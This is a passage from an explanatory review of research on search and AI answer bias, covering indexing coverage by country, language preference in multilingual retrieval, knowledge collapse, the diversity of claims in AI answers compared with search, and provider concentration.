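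The shortage of pages in languages such as Swahili or Nepali largely explains why people who search in them get English sources, but not why Nigerians who search in English get American ones. Researchers would need to count pages by country to explain that, and the nearest evidence is indirect. In a regression by Ballatore and colleagues, a country's scientific publishing predicted the localness of its search results better than its wealth or connectivity did.

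### Which pages search engines find

In 2002, Vaughan and Thelwall measured how much of the commercial web in China, Taiwan, Singapore and the US three search engines had indexed (*Search Engine Coverage Bias*, 2004). To get a sample that did not depend on any search engine, they had a program guess addresses of up to four letters and keep those that worked. They counted the pages on each site with their own crawler, then searched each engine to see how many of the site's pages it had indexed. The final sample had 521 sites, all in Chinese for China and Taiwan and all in English for Singapore and the US.

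| Sites from | Google | AllTheWeb | AltaVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87% | 83% | 80% |
| Taiwan | 75% | 75% | 4% |
| China | 70% | 61% | 52% |
| Singapore | 56% | 50% | 41% |

The table shows the share of sites that each engine had indexed at all. The gap was even wider in the share of pages indexed per site, which was 89% for a typical American site, 22% for a Chinese one and 3% for a Taiwanese one.

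Language evidently wasn't the reason for the American lead, since Singapore's English sites had lower coverage than China's Chinese sites on Google, AllTheWeb and AltaVista. Incoming links mattered more. The number of links from other sites had a rank correlation with coverage of 0.6 on AllTheWeb and 0.47 on AltaVista, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match perfectly. (Google offered no way to count only links from other sites.) When Vaughan and Thelwall divided each site's coverage by its number of links, the American lead disappeared.

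That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. An engine can't index more than 100% of a site, so a fully indexed site with 100 links scores 0.01 per link, while one with two links scores 0.5. A country with well-linked sites would therefore score lower on this measure even if links had no effect on indexing. Links and language also can't explain why AltaVista held 4% of the Taiwanese sites when Google held 75% of them.

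A larger follow-up in 2005 sampled 1,664 sites in the same four countries and added government, university and non-profit sites. Excluding university sites, Google, Yahoo, MSN and Yahoo's Chinese service had indexed on average 92% of the American sites, 87% of the Taiwanese, 83% of the Singaporean and 75% of the Chinese. The engines covered Taiwanese and Singaporean non-profit sites slightly better than American ones. But the gap in Google's coverage between American and Chinese commercial sites had widened from 17 percentage points in 2002 to 23 in 2005.

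Again, language made no difference, and the sites the engines had indexed had more incoming links than those they had missed. This time, however, links did not seem to explain the differences between countries. An early start on the web is also a doubtful explanation, at least for MSN, because Microsoft built that index from scratch and released it only in February 2005. So links help an individual site, but the two studies disagree about whether they explain the American advantage.

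### How an early lead can grow

Vaughan and Thelwall attribute the American lead to cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success more likely. American companies went online first, so crawlers had longer to find their sites. Sites also tend to link to others in their own country. Since crawlers follow links to find new sites, a new American site is more likely to be linked from one they already know. Once it is indexed, its own links lead crawlers to more American sites.

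Suppose a search engine has indexed 80% of American sites and 50% of Singaporean ones, and sites link only to others in their own country. A new site in each country then receives one link from a randomly chosen site. The engine has an 80% chance of finding the new American site and a 50% chance of finding the Singaporean one, so its coverage of new sites is likely to be as unequal as its coverage of old ones, even though its crawler treats every link alike. If each new site receives two links, the chances rise to 96% and 75%, and the gap narrows.

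Vaughan and Thelwall therefore expected the gap to last while the web grew exponentially everywhere, and to fade if growth slowed enough for the engines to catch up. They also mention that countries that use the web little may attract more than their share of links from abroad, which would tend to narrow the gap.

Jeanneney and Graham feared a similar loop in ranking. Rankings are less likely to even out than index coverage, because an index can grow to hold everyone's pages but the first screen of results can't. However, neither of the coverage studies measured rankings, and their indexing figures are now more than 20 years old.

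Vaughan and Thelwall conclude that the engines' owners did not favour American sites deliberately, but they think the bias could still do harm. If a tenth of a country's people shop through an engine that indexes their own country poorly, the country will lose trade, because the engine will send those shoppers to foreign firms and bring in few foreign customers. They think other countries could reasonably demand affirmative action from the major engines, although they note that national search engines might fill the gap.

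Intent matters for both blame and the remedy, because telling a company to stop favouring American sites achieves nothing if no rule in its software favours them. The argument that American sites have more links because they are better holds only if people saw the competing pages and chose the better ones, which they could not do if the search engine had missed some of those pages.

### The same facts in several languages

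Retrieval and citation by language models are easier to study experimentally, because researchers can control which documents are available to the model. On the live web, English pages might be favoured because they are longer or more accurate. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024), in *Faux Polyglot*, ruled this out by using documents about an invented festival and an invented war. They produced two partly contradictory versions of the facts about each, then machine-translated the documents so that the same material existed in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. No model could have learned about these events in training.

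Sharma and colleagues first tested retrieval. An embedding model turns the question and each document into a list of numbers, and the software picks the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's. The researchers ran 43 questions in each of the five languages through eight such models. On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the question, compared with the roughly 20% expected if language had made no difference.

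The researchers then gave language models two documents, each giving a different version of the facts, and compared the models' answers with the two versions.

| Where the answer came from | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Document in the language of the question | 42% |
| Document in another language | 30% |
| Both | 9% |
| Neither | 20% |

When the two documents contradicted each other, the models followed the one in the language of the question 35% of the time and the other 12% of the time. But when only one document contained the fact asked about, its language made little difference (41% against 40%). The models could evidently read the foreign-language documents well enough. They used them when a question asked for a particular fact found only there, but that is little help to people who don't know enough to ask about it.

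English had an advantage only when neither document was in the language of the question. In those cases, the models drew on English documents 49% of the time and on Arabic ones 40%, with German, Chinese and Hindi in between. In retrieval, the language favoured after that of the question depended on the model. For questions in German, Chinese and Hindi, an older OpenAI embedding model and one from Voyage favoured Arabic, while OpenAI's next generation favoured English. The documents were the same in every case, so these differences must come from how the companies built and trained their models. The language models Sharma and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date.

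Later work on retrieval finds a stronger preference for English. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) retrieved documents in many languages, translated them into the language of the question and ranked them again. Since the content stayed the same, any change in rank showed the effect of language. On a preference scale based on these changes, English documents scored close to the maximum, and often higher than documents in the question's own language. *All Languages Matter* (2026) examines rerankers, the programs that make a final selection from the retrieved documents. With one widely used reranker, about 60% of the candidates were in English or the language of the question.

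A preference for the language of the question isn't necessarily a fault, and *MLAIRE* (2026) treats it as part of what users legitimately want. The paper also compares answers based on an English passage with answers based on an equivalent passage in the user's language. For questions not in English, the English passages made answers substantially less accurate and more often in the wrong language. Retrieving a Hindi page for a Hindi question may therefore lead to a better answer, even if it hides what English speakers have written.

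### Preference or poor reading

Ki and colleagues' citation experiment, in which accuracy fell when they translated the supporting document out of English, controls for quality in a different way. They started from real questions and documents, and kept a sentence only if at least two of three AI judges agreed on the best supporting document and a separate program confirmed that it supported the sentence. This left 792 sentences. Each had one correct source, and only that source's language changed, so a difference in quality between English and Swahili publishers can't explain the results.

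Accuracy across the six models fell by an average of 8 percentage points for Spanish, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. The drop varied widely between models. For Swahili, it was 12 points with Gemma 3 27B and 38 with Aya 23 8B, although Aya's developers had trained it specifically to handle many languages. The drop was also larger when the document was in the middle of the list than at either end.

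Ki and colleagues call this a language preference, but a model that reads Swahili badly would make the same mistakes. Their second experiment, which gave each model one relevant and one irrelevant document, doesn't distinguish between these explanations either. Accuracy fell when they translated the relevant document and rose when they translated the irrelevant one. A model that prefers English would show this pattern, but so would one that barely understands the translated text, because it would be less able to use the relevant document and less distracted by the irrelevant one.

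The single-fact questions in *Faux Polyglot* better distinguish poor reading from a preference for some languages over others, because models that could find a fact in a foreign-language document still tended to pass over that document when another contradicted it. However, *Faux Polyglot* did not test languages with as little training text as Swahili. For those, poor reading may well be most of the problem, and better multilingual training should reduce it, though a model that reads Swahili perfectly could still favour English sources.

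### Answers from training alone

Unlike these experiments, *The silicon gaze* is about what a model does when it answers without looking anything up. Between March and May 2025, Kerche and colleagues sent 20.3 million queries in English to GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's programming interface. Each query named two places and asked a question such as which was safer, which was smarter or which had better bread, and the model had to reply with one name.

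Kerche and colleagues had a model compare places in 311 ways, such as which is "smarter". For countries, they tested every pair of the 197 in both orders, which takes 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries per comparison. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost one if the model rejected it both times. Rich countries generally did well. For "smarter", every high-income country was in the top group, and most African countries were in the lowest. The researchers describe five kinds of bias behind the rankings.

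| Bias | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Favours places with plenty of accessible text, mostly in English | France ranks first for "artsy" people, China only in the middle |
| Pattern | Repeats words that often occur together | Rich countries rank as "smarter" |
| Averaging | Reduces varied sources to one popular summary | Iran ranks first for poetry |
| Trope | Recycles stereotypes | Costa Rica ranks first for "vibes" |
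| Proxy | Substitutes something countable for a vague quality | The United States and Israel rank high for "entrepreneurial spirit", perhaps because of venture capital |

The examples are plausible, but Kerche and colleagues inferred the causes from maps of the results. They did not test these causes and could not see the training data. They attribute Western Sahara's last place for musicians to a lack of text, and Iran's first place for poetry to a few strong associations in what little text there is. If scarce text can explain both a first and a last place, availability bias is hard to disprove. The researchers acknowledge that the five types overlap and that the scheme is their own interpretation.

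Forcing the model to choose also exaggerates small differences. The researchers used a setting that makes the model give its most likely answer nearly every time, so a slight tendency to choose Germany over Brazil scores the same as an overwhelming one. In ordinary use, ChatGPT tends to answer such questions at length and with qualifications. The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini for its low cost after finding only a 3% difference from the larger GPT-4o in a single comparison, and both models are now old. They tested only in English, so they can't show whether asking in Portuguese would have helped Brazil.

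The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) claims more than the evidence supports. To show that a model amplifies a bias, researchers would need to compare its rankings with those in its training text, or with people's answers or search results. Kerche and colleagues left comparisons with other measures for later work. They do show that GPT-4o-mini, without a search engine, ranked places in an order that often follows wealth and visibility.

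### What would separate the explanations

Limited supply best explains the lack of sources in languages such as Twi and Nepali. Model training is the explanation with the best experimental support, but almost all of that evidence compares English with other languages. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Ki and colleagues varied a document's country while keeping it in English. Any explanation of why American pages are preferred to Nigerian or British ones therefore relies on the older evidence about links, the size of the American web, and any inferences that can be drawn from the rankings of bread and vibes.

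Researchers could estimate how much each stage adds to the bias by following a set of pages through indexing, ranking and citation. Suppose they found 100 equally good pages on malaria, half of them Nigerian and half American. If American pages made up 55% of those Google had indexed, 80% of those in its top results and 82% of those its AI Overview cited, most of the bias would come from ranking. The hard part would be finding the 100 pages without a search engine, though Vaughan and Thelwall's method of guessing addresses offers a start.

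This would locate the bias without showing what caused it. To find the cause, researchers could build a private search system and fill it with copies of the same documents, varying the language, the publisher's country and the number of incoming links independently. If US sources lost their lead once another country had the same number of pages, that would suggest they lead because there are more of them. If they lost it only once the number of links was also equal, that would suggest the cause is how the system ranks pages. If a model still cited a clinic in Chicago more often than one in Lagos for the same English text, the cause would have to be the model's training. Outsiders could run this experiment today with open models, but only Google could run it on its own ranking system.

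## Whether AI answers cover a narrower range of claims than search

To find out whether AI narrows the range of claims people read, researchers have to compare the claims in AI answers with those in search results. Counting sources isn't enough, because pages from twenty countries may all contain the same claims.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Much of the recent worry goes back to a simulation in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024). Peterson defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they believe is available and worth having. By this definition, preserving an entire archive does not help if nobody thinks it is worth visiting.

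A related problem, model collapse, occurs when developers train language models on the output of earlier models and the results get worse. In a test by Shumailov and colleagues that Peterson reproduces, a prompt about medieval church towers led, after nine generations, to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. People, unlike models, can choose what they learn from, so Peterson asks when they would choose well enough to prevent a collapse.

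His simulation represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to learn something through traditional research, learn it more easily from AI, or learn nothing. Research gives them a random point from the whole curve, while AI gives them one only from the middle. The 100 most recent points make up public knowledge. People gain more when their point makes public knowledge match the full curve more closely, and everyone can see how much each method gained people in earlier rounds. So if rare ideas become scarce, they become more valuable, and some people may go looking for them.

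Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). In the default version of his model, the distance after nine generations is 0.09 if AI costs as much as research, 0.22 if it is 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it is half the price.

These results depend heavily on how much the AI leaves out. By default, the AI covers only what lies within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which excludes more than 40% of the curve. When Peterson widens this to two standard deviations, which excludes about 5%, the effect is minimal. People who quickly notice the value of rare knowledge can also make up for a moderate discount.

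A true collapse also requires new generations, which arrive every ten rounds, take existing public knowledge to be the full range of knowledge, and explore only within it. Without them, the tails get thinner but the loss doesn't grow over time. Peterson suggests that a chain of AI systems could have the same effect much faster, for example if someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on Wikipedia pages that people edited with AI.

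The chain can occur without AI-written text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes their own article about them. The article puts the model's answer back on the web, and software that detects AI writing would not flag it. Writers who rely on Google's top results have a similar effect, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

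Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a different cause of collapse. In their model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, and AI advice gives them less reason to make the effort. Knowledge could collapse this way no matter how varied AI answers were. A critique, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), objects that the result depends on how much people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured.

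Peterson's simulation likewise shows what would happen if AI left out much of what people could otherwise learn, but it does not test whether AI does this. He calls the simulation's curve a metaphor. In a small test, he also asked four models, all now very old, what philosophers think human well-being depends on. Aristotle accounted for up to 20% of the names and traditions in replies to the simplest prompts. When Peterson asked about one region of the world at a time, the evenness of the answers rose from 0.55 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 means that every possible answer is equally common. He did not compare the models with a search engine.

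### How to count claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025, since updated) compared the range of claims in AI answers and search results. They measured epistemic diversity, which they define as the diversity of claims about the world in a set of responses. They tested 27 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT), released between late 2022 and August 2025. Of the 155 topics, 30 were general, such as democracy and plastic waste, and 125 were people, events and other subjects from 12 countries, such as Nelson Mandela and the Falklands War.

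For each topic, every model answered 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay, once from training alone and once with text retrieved from the web. This produced 1.7 million responses. A language model then split the responses into single claims, three sentences at a time, and found 70 million, or about 41 per response.

Software then grouped the claims by meaning, adding a claim to a group only if it and a claim already there implied each other. A looser test of similarity would have missed important differences. On one common measure, the statements that Claude Shannon is and is not the father of information theory score 0.94 out of 1 for similarity.

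To turn the groups into a score, Wright and colleagues used Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*, and a score twice as high means twice as much diversity. Suppose a model makes four different claims about K-pop, with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first contributes −0.7 × ln 0.7, or about 0.25, and each of the others contributes about 0.23. The sum is 0.94, and e^0.94 is about 2.6, so the model's claims are as diverse as about 2.6 equally common claims. The score would be exactly 4 if each claim had a share of 0.25, but it is lower because the model repeats one claim so often.

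Wright and colleagues compared the models using equally complete samples rather than samples of equal size. A repetitive model may produce most of its claims within a few dozen responses, while a more varied one keeps producing new ones, so samples of equal size would understate the difference in variety. The researchers estimated how complete each sample was from the number of claims that occurred only once or twice, then randomly discarded claims from the more complete samples until the estimates matched.

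For comparison, the researchers analysed the claims on the top 40 pages Google returned for the name of each topic, such as "democracy". This sample was much less complete than those from the models, and the researchers couldn't add the missing claims, so the score for search is probably too low.

### Search ahead, but models catching up

| Source of the claims | Average Hill-Shannon score |
|---|---|
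| Models, from training alone | 940 |
| Models, with retrieved web text | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the best model | 2,621 |
| Google's top 40 pages | 3,110 |

Search scored 18.7% higher for diversity than GPT-5 and about twice as high as the average model with retrieval. Still, diversity rose over the three years in every model family except Qwen, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains in a single generation. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so if that trend has continued, the best current models may have caught up with search.

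Larger models made less diverse claims than smaller ones. Small models scored about 219 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models scored 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same statements. The pattern may not hold for the biggest commercial systems, since GPT-5 scored highest of all, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its models.

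Wright and colleagues describe the 18.7% gap as a lower bound, but that accounts only for the incomplete sample of web pages. Errors in grouping claims could mean the true gap is smaller. An automated check found that about 14% of the claims the software left ungrouped belonged in a group, and every missed match makes a source look more diverse. Forty web pages by different authors probably vary more in wording than 200 essays by one model, so the software may have missed more matches among the web pages. *emb-diversity* (2026) found this kind of difference when it compared about 800 human essays with AI essays on the same topics. The two sets varied about equally in meaning, but the human essays varied much more in style.

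Search was also more varied than the models when Wright and colleagues measured how similar whole responses were to one another. But on that measure, most models had hardly changed over time, and neither retrieval nor model size made a difference. The evidence that search is more varied is therefore stronger than the evidence that models have improved. Wright and colleagues still have a fair reason to prefer their own method, because of how a similarity score treats the two statements about Shannon.

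Neither method checks whether claims are true, so a web page full of invented facts about nuclear weapons would raise the score for search, and a model's inventions would raise its own score.

### Whose claims the models repeat

When models answered from training alone, topics for most countries had similar diversity scores, but those for Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil scored higher. Adding retrieved web text raised diversity most for general topics and for the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The gain was larger where the search results were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics.

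Wright and colleagues set Google's location to the United States, which may have left out pages about other countries. Someone searching from Addis Ababa might have found more varied pages about the Tigray War. The audits of citations by country support this possibility, because changing the location often changed the sources.

The researchers also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local languages of eight countries. For five countries, the claims covered the English articles significantly better than the local ones, and for none did they cover the local articles significantly better. The models also reflected Wikipedia's coverage of American topics better than its coverage of topics from any other country.

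This result is less surprising because all the prompts were in English. A model that answers in Korean might use more of what Korean Wikipedia contains. The comparison also depends on article length, since a longer article has more for a model's claims to match. But the result does apply to many people who ask in English about a country whose language they can't read. They will mostly learn what English speakers have written about that country.

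### Many valid answers, few of them given

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of invented claims by counting only valid answers. They asked ten models to write about a well-known member of a profession, such as a physicist or a chemist, and to prove a mathematical theorem. Each kind of request has many good answers.

Averaged over the prompts about professions, each model gave between 1.9 and 4 different valid names in ten tries, depending on the model. All ten models together named only 2% to 24% of the people on the reference lists, depending on the profession. In 100 attempts, the models named only about 6% of the physicists on a Wikipedia list, and Einstein came up most often. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but in ten attempts the models gave only Euclid's.

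The models could often produce more answers than they initially gave. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar distinguish *accessible* diversity, which ordinary prompts bring out, from *latent* diversity, which appears only when someone keeps asking for new answers and rules out the earlier ones. In the most extreme case, accessible diversity was about a hundredth of latent diversity. Users can get some of the missing answers without any special technique, because every model gave more valid names when the researchers asked for several at once or followed up with requests for alternatives. Making the output more random added little.

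When the researchers repeatedly asked the models for someone new, 22% of rounds failed to add a valid name, usually because the model repeated one they had already ruled out. Some models began to make mistakes, and 71% of Qwen 2.5's names were invalid.

These results don't show that AI is narrower than search, because Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar did not run the same requests through a search engine. A search for "famous physicist" would probably put Einstein near the top too. A Wikipedia list of physicists is also a demanding benchmark, because it includes people whom few would call famous. The researchers say that the standard answer is often the right one to give. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is enough for a student who wants one proof, but not for one who wants to learn different methods of proof.

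### One answer against one page of results

Wright and colleagues compared hundreds of responses with dozens of full pages, but a person usually sees one answer or one page of results. Two studies compare a single answer with a single page of results, and their findings seem to conflict at first.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, sent more than 11,000 English queries to Google with the location set to each of 243 countries. They measured how much the sentences or bullet points in an AI Overview differed in meaning, and did the same for the text snippets on the first page of ranked results. The AI Overviews were less varied on every kind of topic. To check that this wasn't just because one author's sentences sound alike, the researchers had a program paraphrase a quarter of the material in the same way throughout, and the gap widened.

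Their measure gives higher scores to items that are further apart, but distance isn't always useful. A search for "jaguar" that brings up both cars and cats scores well, even though most people want only one of the two.

The gap almost disappears in an earlier paper by Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*. They sent 4,706 English queries to Google and five AI systems. They then used a language model to identify the main concepts in the responses to each query, and calculated the share that each system mentioned. Google's top ten snippets covered 78% on average, and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. The first five snippets were usually enough for high coverage.

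Both findings can be true, because a single answer may touch on as many subjects as ten snippets while its sentences are closer in meaning, since they form one explanation. Search did have an advantage when the query was vague or ambiguous, such as "what is an example of inequality?". A list of results can offer several interpretations of a query, while a short answer tends to settle on one. On the queries where the systems agreed least, the snippets covered 67% of the concepts and AI Overviews covered 55%.

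AI answers also leave out disagreement that appears in search results. For questions that allow only "yes", "no" or a mixed answer, Google's top ten results all took the same position only 16% of the time. An AI system gives a single answer, and only 26% of those answers were mixed. When the researchers repeated a question after five minutes, the AI answer changed in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the system. For example, Google's AI Overview first answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later answered that it does.

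This complicates any count of claims across many responses. Wright and colleagues' method would count the two statements about Soria as different claims, and so as greater diversity. But each user sees only one, with no sign that anyone might disagree.

### Citations that suggest more variety than the text contains

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, examined 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. They compared GPT-4o-mini without web search, the same model with web search, Google's AI Overviews and Google's ranked results. They call it an "answer bubble" when someone gets one system's version of a subject and doesn't realise that another system would have given a different one.

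The 100 sites that AI Overviews cited most had a Jaccard overlap of 0.68 with the top 100 in Google's ranked results. GPT-4o-mini with search had an overlap of 0.25 with the ranked results. The model cited a median of three sources and almost never used social media or forums, which made up 13.4% of the ranked results and 8.5% of the citations in AI Overviews.

Huang and colleagues then split a sample of answers into single statements and estimated how well each cited page supported them. When an AI Overview cited a forum or social media page, its text matched that page about 22 percentage points less than average. Pages with a negative tone were about 14 points below average, and Wikipedia was about 5 points above. Readers who judge an AI Overview by its list of sources may therefore think it reflects ordinary people's experiences and complaints more than it does. Some of this may be harmless,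 since short pages also matched poorly and a forum comment often has little to summarise.

AI answers also sounded more certain when they drew on search. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text without search, 1.5% with search, and 1.0% of the text in Google's AI Overviews. The difference between the two GPT-4o-mini figures is more informative, because only the search tool changed. AI Overviews use a different model and a shorter format, either of which could explain part of the further drop. Huang and colleagues did not compare the answers with the snippets in ranked search results, so they can't show that people who switch from search to AI see fewer expressions of doubt.

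*Answer Bubbles* did not measure the range of claims, so it is better evidence about sources and tone. Its queries are also about eight years old, mostly factual, and all sent from one place in the United States.

### Whether a reader would notice

Huang and colleagues say they don't know whether users would notice the differences they found. A rough calculation suggests that someone reading one answer, or even ten, would not notice the gap that Wright and colleagues measured. Suppose GPT-5 draws on 2,621 equally common claims about a topic and the web on 3,110, and two people each read 41 claims at random, about as many as an average response contains. On average, they would have 41 × 41 ÷ 2,621, or about 0.64, claims in common if they used GPT-5, and 0.54 if they used the web. In reality some claims are far more common than others, so they would share more in both cases.

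Reading habits probably matter more. Someone who opens three links and reads them through will learn things that a short AI Overview has no room for, but most people don't do this. Aral and colleagues cite Pew Research Center figures showing that Google users clicked on an ordinary result in only 15% of visits without an AI summary and 8% of visits with one. Without an AI Overview, users who don't click would see only a few snippets, and the comparison of concepts in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* suggests that they lose little by reading the overview instead when the question is clear. They lose more when the question is ambiguous or disputed, because the snippets might have shown them that sources disagree.

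Not everyone who uses search benefits fully from 40 varied pages. People who type the same words in the same place see much the same links, and most stop after the first few. A fairer test would compare 200 people's AI answers with the top three search results each person would have got for their own wording. None of these researchers ran that test, and search's lead might shrink considerably if they did.

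The rest of the 40 pages still matter because a few people read them. In Peterson's model, the people who explore the tails keep rare ideas in circulation for everyone else. He suggests that for every hundred people who read a one-paragraph summary of a book, someone should read the book. A journalist or teacher who reads as far as the thirtieth result does something similar. If people like that switch to AI answers faster than the answers improve, public knowledge could become narrower even while each new AI model gives more diverse answers than the last.

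## Whether having few providers narrows what people see

Google handles about 16 billion searches a day, according to Aral and colleagues. They also cite an estimate that in August 2025 Google had 92% of AI search traffic, while ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Copilot, Grok, Claude and Google's own Gemini shared the other 8%. The estimate is more than a year old, and it depends on what counts as AI search, since many people see Google's AI Overviews without asking for them.

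The Hill-Shannon formula that Wright and colleagues applied to claims can also turn market shares into an effective number of providers. A market split 92 to 8 between two companies is about as varied as one with 1.3 equal companies. Dividing the 8% evenly among seven assistants raises the number only to 1.5.

Some of the alternatives also depend on another company's index. Yagci, Sünkler and colleagues (2022) report in *A Comparison of Source Distribution and Result Overlap in Web Search Engines* that Yahoo and Ecosia took their results from Microsoft's Bing. DuckDuckGo drew on Bing, Yahoo and the Russian engine Yandex, while Metager, a German service, combined several engines, including Bing and Yandex. These arrangements may have changed since, but at the time someone who switched from Yahoo to Ecosia still got results from Bing's index. AI assistants can also rely on other companies for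 search, as ChatGPT does when it sends queries to outside search providers.

### When everyone relies on the same system

Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many people or organisations rely on the same algorithm. The best-known theory of it, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), is about hiring. Firms can rank applicants with shared software or their own judgement. Even if the software is more accurate than any one firm's judgement, hiring can get worse when every firm uses it, because they all make the same mistakes.

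Suppose two firms each hire one person from a pool with one outstanding applicant, and chance decides which firm chooses first. The software ranks that applicant first 70% of the time and near the bottom otherwise. Each firm's own judgement picks the applicant 50% of the time, independently of the other firm and of the software. A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant is then:

| | Rival uses the software | Rival uses its own judgement |
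|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the software | 35% | 52.5% |
| Firm uses its own judgement | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Each firm does better with the software whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. One of them then hires the applicant 70% of the time, because the software makes the same mistake for both. If both had used their own judgement, one of them would have hired the applicant 75% of the time (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). The best result is 85%, when one firm uses the software and the other uses its own judgement.

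Search differs from hiring because a page is still available after someone has read it. Suppose the same percentages are readers' chances of finding an important page. Each reader does best with the engine that finds it 70% of the time, but if ten readers all use that engine for the same search, there is a 30% chance that none of them finds the page. If they use ten independent engines that each find it half the time, that chance falls to about 0.1%. The group is therefore better informed with the worse engines, even though each reader is less likely to find the page alone, provided that readers tell one another what they find.

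People who use the same engine don't see all the same errors, because they word their queries differently and because an AI answer to the same query can change within five minutes, as the previous section showed. But if a page is missing from the engine's index, none of its users will find it there, however they word the query.

The loss may also be small overall. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most welfare that a related kind of hiring market can lose to monoculture, and concludes that the risk does not seem grave. But overall welfare doesn't show who bears the loss. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) asks whether monoculture leads employers and other decision-makers to turn down the same people everywhere. A Ghanaian health site that Google overlooks is in a similar position. Readers may lose little if an American page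 answers their question equally well, but the site loses most of its potential audience.

### One company's decisions in 243 countries

Aral and colleagues show how quickly one provider can change what people see. Google's AI Overviews appeared in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 a year later. The researchers sent Google the same 12,000 queries in both years, with the location set to each of 243 countries, so changes in what people search for can't explain the increase.

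In most of the 229 countries, between 55% and 70% of the queries produced an AI Overview in 2025. Rwanda, Ukraine and Venezuela went from none to more than 55% in a year. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had none, and Iceland, where nearly everyone is online, had them for only 7.4% of queries. A query's country had become a better predictor of whether an AI answer appeared than its topic or style.

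The change was greatest for Covid. Google answered 1% of Covid queries with AI in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Only half of these answers showed any references, compared with 92% of AI answers on other subjects. Aral and colleagues link the change to Donald Trump's return to office, because on his first day he signed an order ending federal efforts against misinformation online. The timing is consistent with this, but Google was also expanding AI Overviews on every other topic, and the researchers had no evidence from inside Google. If American politics did influence Google's decision, it affected what people in more than 200 other countries read about Covid.

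The rollout probably also affected which sites people saw. AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most visited websites significantly more often than ranked results did, and to less visited sites significantly less often. They also cited more centrist and right-leaning sources and fewer left-leaning ones. The ranked results were still on the page, but the click figures in the previous section suggest that fewer people use them when an AI summary appears.

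More competition may not have prevented this. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity launched similar products at about the same time, so ten smaller search companies might well have added AI answers too. But they probably would not all have chosen the same countries, month and policy on Covid.

### Whether other search engines show other sources

Sceptics such as Grimmelmann think that competing engines have biases of their own, and the evidence on links supports them. Yagci and colleagues analysed the top ten results from four engines for 3,537 queries that were trending in Germany and the United States between November 2021 and March 2022. They calculated the Jaccard overlap between the websites in the results.

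| Engines compared | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Bing | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Google and DuckDuckGo | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Bing and DuckDuckGo | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Bing and Metager | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Engines that used Bing's index had much more in common with Bing than with Google, so the four brands offered something closer to two sets of sources, which differed considerably. In the American results, CNN and Fox News were among the 50 most common sites on all three alternatives but not on Google, while Facebook and TikTok were among the top 50 only on Google.

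Google showed the largest number of different websites in both countries, so switching from it to another engine would not by itself have given people a wider range. In the American results, Google showed 4,085 websites, and each of the other three showed about 3,500 to 3,600. In all four engines, a few popular sites made up a large share of the results, and Wikipedia was the most common. People gained variety mainly by using a second engine as well as Google, just as the two firms in the hiring example do best when only one of them uses the software.

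Trending searches are mostly about celebrities, sport and the day's news, where dozens of sites carry much the same story, so a low overlap in websites may mean little for what people learn. Yagci and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Agrawal that compared the content of Google and Bing results, not just their addresses, and found heavy overlap in a small sample of 67 queries.

The choice of engine can also affect which countries' sources people see. In the Latin American news audit by Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, Google returned the fewest domestic outlets, so some people there could have seen more of their own country's press by switching engines.

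### National search engines

Jeanneney wanted Europe to have its own search engines. China built its own, and its market was less concentrated than Europe's, which Google dominated. According to figures in *China's Digital Nationalism* (Zhang, 2020), Baidu had 56% of searches in China in 2014, 360 Search 29% and Sogou 13%. These shares are equivalent to about 2.8 providers of equal size, by the formula applied to AI search above.

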